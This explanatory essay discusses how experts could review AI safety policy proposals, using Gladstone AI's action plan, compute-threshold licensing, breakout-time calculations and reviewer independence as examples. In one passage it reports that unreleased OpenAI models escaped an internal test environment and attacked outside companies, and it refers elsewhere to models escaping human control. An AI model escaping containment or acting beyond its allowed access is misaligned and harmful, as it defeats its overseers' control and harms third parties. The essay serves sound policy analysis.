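# Expert review of AI safety policy recommendations

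## Why a policy report asks experts to check its recommendations

In AI safety policy, expert review means that experts who did not write a proposal examine it and its supporting argument. They assess whether a policy, such as a licensing rule, an export control or a new agency, would do what its authors expect, rather than examining an AI model. People who write such proposals often add that experts should check them, but seldom say which experts or how.

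In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI, published *Defense in Depth*, a prominent example of a policy report that asks experts to check its recommendations. The State Department commissioned the action plan in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract and received it on 26 February 2024, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) concede in the executive summary that some of their recommendations "may be flawed and should be vetted by relevant subject-matter experts". A recommendation is a proposal that a named actor take a stated action, such as that Congress create a licensing agency. A subject-matter expert is a person with specialist knowledge that bears on the recommendation, such as knowledge of chip design, administrative law or biosecurity.

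The three authors worked on the plan for thirteen months and spoke with over two hundred people in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI laboratories. A notice on the first page states that the views are the authors' own and not those of the US government. The plan has five "lines of effort". The executive branch would first set interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain and an observatory to monitor the field. Meanwhile, the government would train its staff, prepare for incidents, and pay for safety research and standards. Congress would then create a regulator with licensing powers and establish civil and criminal liability, and diplomats would work to add the safeguards to international law. Some of these proposals are drastic. Time reported that the authors want Congress to outlaw training runs above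 a certain amount of computing power, and want the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), possibly with jail as a penalty.

Harris and colleagues say they want their recommendations checked because AI governance involves several unsolved questions in engineering, policy and fundamental research. One example is the limit on training, a compute threshold that sets the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Judging such a threshold requires knowing roughly how much computation a dangerous capability takes, how fast better algorithms are lowering that figure, whether an agency could lawfully enforce the limit, and whether chip buyers would go abroad. These questions call for different expertise, and few teams of three have all of it. A mistake in either direction could be serious, since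 Harris and colleagues think the risks are irreversible and acknowledge that excessive regulation may harm innovation and competition.

### Two hundred conversations are not a review

Two hundred people, many of them experts, gave their views while the plan was being written. This consultation was not a check on the plan, because the authors were free to use or ignore whatever they heard.

The introduction to GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with the co-author Jeremie Harris, says Gladstone asked people in and around AI which risks kept them up at night. An engineer who answers by describing poor security at a laboratory gives evidence of a problem, but does not judge whether a federal licensing agency would fix it. Harris told GZERO that the team already knew the field's main contributors, many of them personally, and that it also sought out sceptics about AI risk. This seems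 a sensible way to learn a field, though the team still chose whom to interview and how to interpret the answers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how representative the published testimony is. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, noticed that the plan's account of unprepared laboratories rested on three people out of about two hundred. He pointed out that a sceptic could take these for the three most worried, and asked what percentage of interviewees thought their own laboratory unprepared. The plan's estimate of the odds that AI would lead to "global and irreversible effects" drew a similar complaint. The plan reported answers from technical sources ranging from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, recounts that Harris later wrote that the team had put the question to only "5-10" people.

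Something closer to a review did take place before publication. Harris told GZERO that Gladstone held workshops where officials and weapons experts from across the US government were asked to "red-team" the recommendations, that is, attack them in search of weaknesses. This is valuable because the participants examined the proposals themselves. But Harris did not say which recommendations they attacked or what the team changed as a result, so the workshops are not evidence for any particular proposal. Gladstone still asked for vetting when it published the report, so it evidently did not consider the workshops sufficient.

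### Who asks, who answers, who must respond

Consultation and expert review are easy to confuse with each other, and with three further ways in which outsiders pronounce on a policy.

| Process | Who asks | Who answers | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The authors, while writing | People the authors choose | Nobody |
| Expert review | The authors or their sponsor, once a full draft exists | Specialists who did not write it | The authors, to each comment |
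| Public comment | Usually a government body | Anyone who wishes to | The government body, where the law requires it |
| Endorsement | The authors or a campaign | Supporters | Nobody |
| Evaluation after adoption | A legislature, an auditor or the responsible department | Evaluators with data on the policy in force | Whoever runs the policy |

Public comment often brings in experts. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists responded with policy advice, which *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Stephenson, Langevin et al., 2025) describes. When a California working group published a draft report on frontier AI models, the legal researchers at LawAI wrote in to agree that thresholds are useful though imperfect, and compared them to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour,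 which is no less arbitrary than one of 66. These commenters were informed, but they chose their own topics. If no chip engineer writes in, nobody checks the claims about chips, whereas the organiser of an expert review has to notice that gap and fill it.

Expert review and public comment can run side by side. The White House budget office (OMB) took public comments before issuing its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), which set rules for reviewing the most important science that federal agencies publish. In its replies to the commenters, OMB noted that agencies must let the public take part in planning a peer review, but warned against open-ended comment periods, which can delay the review and the final report.

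Endorsements show that people support a proposal, but unlike expert review, they don't test its recommendations. Krietzberg quotes the campaign group Control AI, which found it "heartening" that officials were taking the subject seriously, and Ed Newton-Rex, head of the nonprofit Fairly Trained, who called Gladstone's plan "extremely important". In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to put such a prohibition into effect. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual unit for training computation). The signatures show that many people want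 a prohibition, but not whether 10<sup>24</sup> is the right limit. Scher and colleagues themselves write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

Evaluation after adoption can use data on how the policy turned out, which a reviewer never has. Harris and colleagues leave room for such evaluation, since they expect regulators to set their own thresholds and update them as the technology changes. This works well for most policies, because regulators can try a rule, measure its effects and adjust it. But if a catastrophe is irreversible, as Harris and colleagues fear, an evaluation that finds the rule too weak may come too late to help, so checking the rule beforehand matters more.

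### What happened to the request

Harris and colleagues named no reviewers in their request, proposed no method and set no deadline. The State Department was one possible reviewer, since the title page describes the plan as "produced for review" by the department. The department did not answer Time's requests for comment, but an official confirmed to CNN that it had commissioned the work and stressed that the contents do not represent the government's views.

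Individual experts responded in public, mostly to parts of the plan. Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, commented to Time on a summary of the proposed training limit. He made a political forecast that its adoption was "extremely unlikely". He also raised a substantive objection that US law has limited reach, so a ban on publishing large models might only move the open-source community to Europe. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that securing the supply chain was a good idea and that all five lines of effort offered reasonable ways forward. But he doubted that human-level AI was near, or that governments could control the technology even with laws. The harshest quotations in Krietzberg's article, from the computer scientists Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Timnit Gebru,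 are about arguments for extinction risk in general and should not be read as judgments of the plan.

Mowshowitz came closest to providing the requested review, though as a commentator rather than a specialist in each field. Mowshowitz liked the proposal's structure but thought its thresholds were far too low. The plan's tiers put training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a class too dangerous to permit for now. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the plan would have forbidden a model already in wide use. Mowshowitz put the lowest realistic ceiling at 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times higher. The review also listed objections the plan left unanswered: governments often botch regulation in ways its designers never intended, big companies may capture the regulator, and the plan does not cover what happens if China declines to join.

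A member of the Gladstone team then replied under the post that all of those numbers were illustrations. The team had meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and had said so in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction, remarked that other readers had also missed the point, and advised repeating the warning wherever a reader might see a number on its own, since people will treat an example as a proposal anyway. A reviewer can easily catch this sort of problem in a draft, but here it surfaced only after publication.

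Other readers in that thread gave reasons for keeping the thresholds low. One argued that because algorithms improve, a limit may have to be low enough to exclude GPT-4 today if it is to stay useful. Another added that a legal cap on computation would itself drive researchers to do more with less computation. So competent critics had told the authors both that the numbers were much too low and that they might need to be that low, and nobody was assigned to decide whether the authors had dealt with either point.

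Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the team would keep refining the recommendations with researchers and security experts and might publish updates. Gladstone later briefed Congress and wrote a policy guide for it. In Gladstone AI's announcement, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security praised the team for preparing the department's leaders for generative AI, which does not test the plan itself. No systematic review of each recommendation by experts chosen for the purpose seems to be public.

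### Whether the request is only a disclaimer

A cynic would say that a sentence asking experts to check a report's recommendations was never meant to produce a review. It takes almost no effort to write, and it lets authors propose jail terms while disowning any errors in advance. In the sentence after their request, Harris and colleagues call their plan the most complete framework so far.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a deeper version of this complaint about the requirement that police forces have experts evaluate an AI system before using it. It argues that experts need criteria, a method and a body of evidence, and that the field has agreed on none of these for general-purpose AI, so a call for expert evaluation invokes "expertise that does not yet exist". The argument applies only in part to policy plans. Lawyers know how to determine whether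 an existing statute lets the president impose interim safeguards, but nobody yet knows how to determine whether a model of a given size could escape human control. A request for vetting that groups these questions together will get a firm answer to the first and only opinion on the second.

Later authors have made similar admissions with varying effort. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay on actions that might improve the long-run future, warns that its ideas "aren't deeply vetted" and that many will probably turn out misguided. That is candid, but it doesn't tell a willing expert where to start. The AI Futures Project went much further in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. The next day the project published *Plan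 A*, a list of questions for outsiders to work on. *Plan A* estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8, and says that most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. On the economic model, it says "We aren't economists" and asks for a better one. It also includes Tom Davidson's objection that *AI 2040* would build up computing power which a government could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. The project is considering prizes for useful follow-up work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, has since discussed Davidson's feedback on a Lawfare podcast.

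An economist or a chip specialist could start work from that list, which they could not do from Gladstone's sentence. But the list is still an invitation to further research, and the authors have not committed to answering the responses. To turn it into a review, they would need to give reviewers a charge, meaning the written questions they must answer, and a deadline. They would have to ask each reviewer about conflicts of interest, the financial, professional or personal ties that could sway a judgement. They would also need a response log that lists every comment beside their answer and the change they made. Disputes like the one over Gladstone's thresholds would go to an arbiter, an outsider who judges whether the authors have answered the comments adequately. The US National Academies already use a procedure of this kind for their own reports.

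The charge to reviewers would also have to separate questions experts can settle from those they cannot. Gladstone's example regime aims at a breakout time of 18 months, meaning an actor would need that long to train a model equal to GPT-4 from scratch. Engineers can check whether a given set of limits would achieve that breakout time. But they have no special authority on whether 18 months of warning is worth the limits' downsides, because that is a value judgement.

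## Turning a recommendation into claims that can be tested

Because a recommendation such as "Congress should license large training runs" is neither true nor false, experts can only check the claims that must be true for licensing to work as intended. Most AI policy recommendations rest on seven such claims, of which the first six are factual and the last is a value judgement.

The Gladstone plan's illustrative licensing regime is a good example because it contains a number. Congress would create an agency, which Harris and colleagues call the Frontier AI Systems Administration, to license training above a compute threshold. With that threshold, developers without a licence would need 18 months to build a GPT-4 equivalent (the "breakout time").

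| Claim | In the licensing example | Who can test it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is real | A GPT-4 equivalent could do catastrophic harm | Biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI alignment researchers | Years of wide access to such models without serious harm |
| The measure is technically workable | Inspectors can detect a run above the threshold | Chip and data-centre engineers, auditors | A trial in which a developer hides such a run |
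| It would change the behaviour that causes the problem | Developers without a licence stay well short of GPT-4 | Engineers who train models, economists of regulation | Developers match GPT-4 below the threshold, or move abroad |
| The named actor has the authority and capacity | Congress can create the agency, and the agency can find the staff | Administrative lawyers, former regulators | A legal bar, or a workload far beyond any likely budget |
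| The costs and side effects are tolerable | Licensing costs less than a limit stated in advance | Economists, national security analysts | A credible estimate above that limit |
| It will hold as technology changes | Breakout time stays near 18 months | Researchers who measure progress in algorithms and chips | Breakout time shrinks faster than the agency can revise its rules |
| The trade-off is worth making | 18 months of warning justifies the costs | No expert has special authority | No finding can refute it |

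### Danger, workability and behaviour

Reviewers should test claims about the specific danger a measure addresses, which is often narrower than the danger its proponents describe. Harris and colleagues fear that someone will steal a powerful model and use it as a weapon, or that an AI laboratory will lose control of its own model. There is more evidence for both dangers than there was in 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that current models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and attacked outside companies.

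But none of this evidence concerns GPT-4, and the licence in the example guards against a GPT-4 equivalent. Developers have long since passed that level. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (2025), a set of personal reading notes, reports that more than 30 models exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly GPT-4's scale, and that about two more passed that threshold each month in 2024. It also reports that the training compute of leading models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. If that growth continued, the largest training run three years after GPT-4 would use 64 to 125 times as much computation as GPT-4's. A biosecurity expert could therefore agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still reject the first claim as written, because so many developers already have the capability that the licence is meant to restrict. The recommendation would then need a more capable reference model and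 a new calculation.

An engineer testing whether the licence is workable would first ask how an inspector could know what a company's chips are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit on the inputs to AI research requires companies to report how they use their compute and auditors to verify the reports. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. The requirement applies even to rules that never mention compute, such as one that delays the internal use of new models.

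The agency would also have to decide who deserves a licence. One popular approach requires the developer to make a safety case, a structured argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that auditors, relying on contestable judgements and under pressure to let development continue, would end up approving dangerous models. This is a serious objection to a licence that requires proof of safety, but a weaker one to a licence that requires developers to guard model weights and report training runs, because inspectors can check both. Lifland and Westover both write for the AI Futures Project, which prefers direct limits on research compute, so a review would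 also need engineers from elsewhere.

A workable rule can still fail to change what developers do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity falls as developers improve pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other proposals, because developers could game it. They note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the limit would miss advances made outside pretraining. A compute threshold would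 miss them too if the law counts only pretraining computation. An engineer who has trained large models is more likely to notice this than a lawyer or an economist.

### Authority, capacity and cost

Congress can create a licensing agency, so the licence raises few questions of authority. The interim safeguards in the Gladstone plan raise more, because the executive branch would have to impose them under existing law. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog sets out the difficulty. No US statute explicitly mentions training runs or capability limits, so a president would probably have to use either the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the emergency powers act does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Court also treated the absence of any earlier use of the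 act for tariffs as evidence against the government's reading, and no president has used either act to slow a technology. A blog comment is weak evidence about the law, but an administrative lawyer could assess whether either act would authorise the safeguards. The US National Academies have a rule for their own reports about actors and their authority.

Capacity is easier to put in numbers. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for AI expertise and testing, at least $84 million a year. It had earlier proposed the same budget with a staff of 184, and the America First Policy Institute has suggested $50–100 million. IFP says that managing a response to automated AI research would probably take far more. These budgets are for an advisory and testing body. A licensing agency would also have to process applications, inspect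 data centres and defend its decisions in court, so a licensing proposal would need its own estimate for a former regulator to check.

A claim that costs are tolerable means little without a stated limit on those costs. Economists can estimate the costs of an AI law before it takes effect, as they did for the EU AI Act. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows how to make a cost claim exact. It models a laboratory that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator that limits both the services customers lose and the delay to any new capability. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers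 the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

If that is right, a licence that slows capability research might add little safety relative to the progress it delays. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and the result also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. An economist can check the algebra, but an alignment researcher would have to judge whether extra compute would make models safer at close to the assumed rate.

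A policy can also have strategic drawbacks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down and still stay ahead of China because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack adds that this could fail if China pools its compute when the United States cannot, if export controls break down, or if the United States loses its lead by accident. Specialists in Chinese industry and chip smuggling could look for evidence of the first two.

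### Keeping an 18-month breakout time

The claim that a measure will hold as technology changes can sometimes be tested with a short calculation. Suppose that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that the rules hold anyone without a licence to a fixed rate of computation. For the training to take 18 months, that rate must be about 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Better algorithms then reduce the computation needed to reach the same capability. If the amount needed halves every *h* months, the breakout time after *t* months is

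18 × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> months.

If *h* is 8 months, the breakout time halves three times in two years, from 18 months to 9, then 4.5, then 2.25. The value of 8 is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Compute needed halves every | Breakout time after 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 8 months | 6.4 months | 2.25 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
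| 24 months | 12.7 months | 9 months |

These figures don't account for better hardware. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* has AI chip speed growing 1.35 times a year. If the rules limit the number of chips someone may own rather than their combined speed, two years of that growth would cut a breakout time of 2.25 months to about 1.2. The calculation also assumes that the developer trains from scratch. Someone who steals a finished model has no breakout time, and Harris and colleagues consider such theft a real danger.

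An expert on algorithmic progress would therefore have to supply a range for *h*, and Harris and colleagues would have to say how much warning is enough. If emergency planners need at least six months, the threshold stops giving enough warning after *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(18/6) months, or just under 13 months when *h* is 8. Updating the threshold would solve the problem if regulators were quick enough. To restore the full 18 months after two years, the agency would have to cut the permitted rate of computation to an eighth of the original. That would bring many smaller companies and universities under the licence and raise its cost. Harris and colleagues warn that events could overtake an ordinary policymaking process, so whether the threshold keeps working depends partly on how fast the agency can update it.

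Scher and colleagues try to prevent this erosion in their draft treaty by restricting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Slower research would mean a larger *h*. But inspectors would then have to detect forbidden research as well as large training runs. Research may be easier to hide, so the claim that inspectors can detect violations becomes less likely to hold.

### Where expertise stops

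Elected officials, rather than reviewers, have to decide whether the trade-off is worth making. But many disputes that look like clashes of values are partly factual. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow development without stopping it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an agreement with China. The two may weigh benefits against risks differently, but they also disagree about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, while Amodei seems more optimistic.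 Alignment researchers could examine that question without taking a position on how much risk is acceptable. The charge to reviewers should therefore start with the factual disagreements, because politicians may then have less to decide than it first appeared.

### The chance that every claim holds

A recommendation can fail even when each of its claims is probably true. The chance that all the claims hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first is true, times the chance of the third if the first two are true, and so on:

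P(all) = P(A<sub>1</sub>) × P(A<sub>2</sub> given A<sub>1</sub>) × P(A<sub>3</sub> given A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>) × …

If each of five claims has a 0.8 chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, then by the chain rule of probability the chance that all five are true is about 0.33. With six claims, the number of factual claims in the licensing example, it is about 0.26.

The words "given the ones before" matter because the truth of one claim often affects the probability of another. Suppose reviewers give the agency a 0.5 chance of hiring enough skilled inspectors, and the licence a 0.6 chance of being technically workable. Multiplying these gives 0.3. But skilled inspectors make hidden training runs easier to find. If having enough of them raises the chance that the licence is workable to 0.9, the chance of both is 0.45. An organiser who multiplies separate probabilities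 from a lawyer and an engineer will usually be too pessimistic about claims that support each other. It is better to ask the engineer to assume that the agency has enough skilled inspectors.

The rule is also easy to misuse. A critic can make almost any proposal look hopeless by dividing it into twenty claims, since people rarely give any claim a probability as high as 0.99. A failed claim may be a reason to repair a proposal rather than reject it. If the threshold would last only a year, for example, the proposal can include a yearly revision. A proposal with a 0.26 chance of working fully might still be worth trying if it costs little and could prevent a catastrophe. The individual probabilities are often more useful than their product because they show where improvement would help most. Raising the probability of one claim from 0.5 to 0.9 through a better design increases the product by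 80%, while raising another from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it by less than 6%.

### How IFP divided an open letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. IFP found that the letter gave no specific justification for the three claims it rested on: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response.

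IFP found empirical support for the first claim, with considerable uncertainty. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has doubled about every seven months. In one open-ended research project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, projected in a simple forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

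Automation might not speed up progress, though, and the evidence conflicts. Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress with its recent Mythos models, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August 2026. IFP adds that data shortages could slow progress, or that gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

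The second claim rests more on qualitative argument. IFP describes how faster AI progress could give attackers new capabilities before defenders are ready, make models harder to control, and concentrate power in a leading company. It judges these risks plausible and serious, but hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

IFP had to define "pacing" before it could properly assess the third claim, because the word could cover many policies. It proposes setting thresholds for research activities likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP concludes that whether pacing is a good response depends on how it is implemented, and recommends preparing for it now.

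The letter's first two claims both concern whether the problem is real. Its third covers everything else in the seven claims, including whether pacing is workable, who has the power to impose it and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. IFP was right to define the measure before judging it, because a reviewer asked only whether "pacing" is a good idea could approve a different policy from the one intended.

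IFP then makes 23 recommendations of its own. One of its criteria is that each measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if automated research and its risks never arrive. Better government expertise on AI, for example, might be useful in either case. A measure that meets this criterion depends less on the first claim in its chain, so reviewers can spend more of their time on the others. Outside experts can also test whether the measures meet the criterion, as IFP believes they do.

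### Testing how large the effect is

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also reported the delay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the central passage of the announcement. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reported the next day that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

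The project estimates when a capability would arrive with and without the delay, across a wide range of assumptions, and takes the median difference. Its method is based on predicting capabilities from available computation, an approach that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces back to the 1980s. Later versions of this approach also count better algorithms as extra computation and account for AI speeding up AI research. The six-week delay has little effect in the model because Anthropic stops only a pretraining run, while the rest of its research continues.

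Forecasts of this kind have a poor record on dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 revised the date to 2040. Estimates of a delay are somewhat more reliable, since an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. But an error about how much research depends on new pretraining runs would not cancel out, and Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. Even a delay several times longer than estimated would be well short of six weeks.

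The same modelling gives much larger effects for other measures, such as a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model for AI research.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
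| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research slows only modestly because it continues with the best AI model already in use, which is not far behind the new one. Amodei had written earlier in the autumn that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting periods would not provide that much time. Their result shows that others can reproduce this kind of estimate, but it is not independent evidence that the project's model is right, since they used the same one.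 Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their figure especially needs an outside check because they were promoting the proposal.

A reviewer who asked only whether Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities would answer yes, and would miss that the postponement may be less than a week. The main reason Amodei gave for the delay was to give Anthropic time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and the two-to-three-day estimate does not measure either. A security specialist would have to judge what Anthropic could fix in six weeks. Someone would also have to establish what Anthropic would have done anyway, since one reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause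 simply fell at a natural break between models.

For the licensing example, the claim should be that a threshold would keep unlicensed developers at least 18 months from a stated capability, for a stated number of years, compared with what would happen without the law. The claim that it "would slow down unlicensed developers" is too weak, because a delay of one day would make it true.

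## Choosing the reviewers and keeping them independent

An organiser should settle which claims need testing before looking for reviewers. Someone who starts with names will probably invite famous AI researchers, who can judge whether a model is dangerous but may know nothing about how a federal agency hires inspectors. For each factual claim, the organiser can write down the experience needed to judge it, such as having trained a large model or defended a licensing decision in court, and then find at least two people with that experience, including one who has a reason to think the claim is false.

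For the licence in the Gladstone plan, the list might look like this:

| Claim | One qualified reviewer | A second, likely to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4 equivalent could do catastrophic harm | A biosecurity researcher who has tested how much models help novices | A virologist who thinks the real obstacle is hands-on skill |
| Inspectors can detect a run above the threshold | An engineer who has audited chip use in data centres | An engineer who has split training runs across several sites |
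| Developers without a licence stay well short of GPT-4 | An engineer who trains large models | A developer of open models who gets strong results from little computation |
| Congress can create the agency, and the agency can find the staff | An administrative lawyer | A former official of a licensing agency that fell behind on its applications |
| Licensing costs less than a limit stated in advance | An economist who has costed technology regulation | A security analyst who expects the licence to help China |
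| Breakout time stays near 18 months | A researcher who measures progress in algorithms | A researcher who thinks the usual estimates of that progress are too low |

The table has no row for the claim that 18 months of warning justifies the costs, because that is a value judgement. The list needs fewer than twelve people, since one person can fill several places. For example, an engineer who has split training runs across sites could also judge whether developers would match GPT-4 below the threshold. Two reviewers per claim are enough to produce an argument, but not enough to catch every mistake.

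The second reviewer has to disagree with the claim itself. Greg Allen, who warned that the Gladstone plan might drive open-source developers to Europe, would be a good choice to test whether developers would move abroad. A critic who thinks all talk of extinction is nonsense may be right, but that opinion doesn't help judge whether inspectors can find a hidden training run. Disagreement can also come from people who want stricter rules. Someone who would ban large training runs, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does, will look for ways a licence is too weak.

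Public statements show which way a candidate leans. At the UN Security Council, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Few people are better qualified to judge whether advanced models are dangerous, but an organiser who invited Bengio would also need someone equally qualified who opposes licensing. IAP, a global network of science academies, likewise accepts in its conflict-of-interest policy that a study panel may need a person with a particular view to balance another strongly held one.

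The authors know the field and can suggest reviewers, but somebody else should make the final choice. The US National Academies also keep reviewers anonymous to the committee that wrote the report. Anonymity is especially useful in a field as small as AI safety, where a reviewer may later apply to one of the authors for a job or a grant.

### Company staff as reviewers or witnesses

The people best able to say whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run often work for the companies the inspectors would visit. Outsiders have much less evidence to judge from. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reported that most of the computing power, data and evaluation expertise is in the places that build AI. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the skills to assess the most capable models.

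The main argument for letting company staff act as full reviewers is that they know the technology best. In their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Morse, Trager and Lall write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information" about what AI can do and what its risks are. A panel without such people might approve an inspection method that any practitioner knows how to evade. IAP says more generally that the most competent senior experts in a field often hold posts that look like conflicts of interest, and that they may have gained their insight in those posts.

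The argument for excluding reviewers who work for AI companies is that their employers would gain or lose a great deal from the recommendation. This bias is hard to correct for because its direction is unclear. A large developer might oppose a licensing requirement because of the cost, or support it because smaller rivals could not afford a licence. An engineer from that company could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic about whether licensing would work.

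*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, makes the most forceful case for exclusion. ICCL warned that AI companies could successfully challenge decisions in court if the expert panel that helps to enforce the EU AI Act was not objectively impartial. It also rejected the idea that the European Commission could "actively manage" conflicts of interest, because companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. The legal argument has little force for the review of a think tank's report, which nobody can appeal against in court, but the argument about indirect funding still applies.

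A compromise is to hear company staff as witnesses and leave the judgement to others. Morse and colleagues propose something close to this. Their central committee would admit former employees of companies and governments, but not current employees or consultants who receive substantial pay from them. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with industry ties. A separate industry council would comment on drafts and could add footnotes to the final report if all its members agreed.

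The witness role seems best for the compute-threshold licence. Engineers at two competing companies could each answer a narrow written question, such as how much longer it would take to train a model equivalent to GPT-4 at five sites that each stay below the reporting limit. The organiser would publish the answers with the employers' names, and the independent reviewers would assess them. But witnesses choose what to reveal, and their employers may forbid them to reveal much. Former employees can fill some of the gaps, but the organiser should ask whether they still own shares in the company.

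The European Commission divided the roles in a similar way when it organised the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and nearly a thousand participants commented on it, including staff of companies that would later decide whether to sign. This kept the companies from controlling the wording, but influence was still unequal, since the model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

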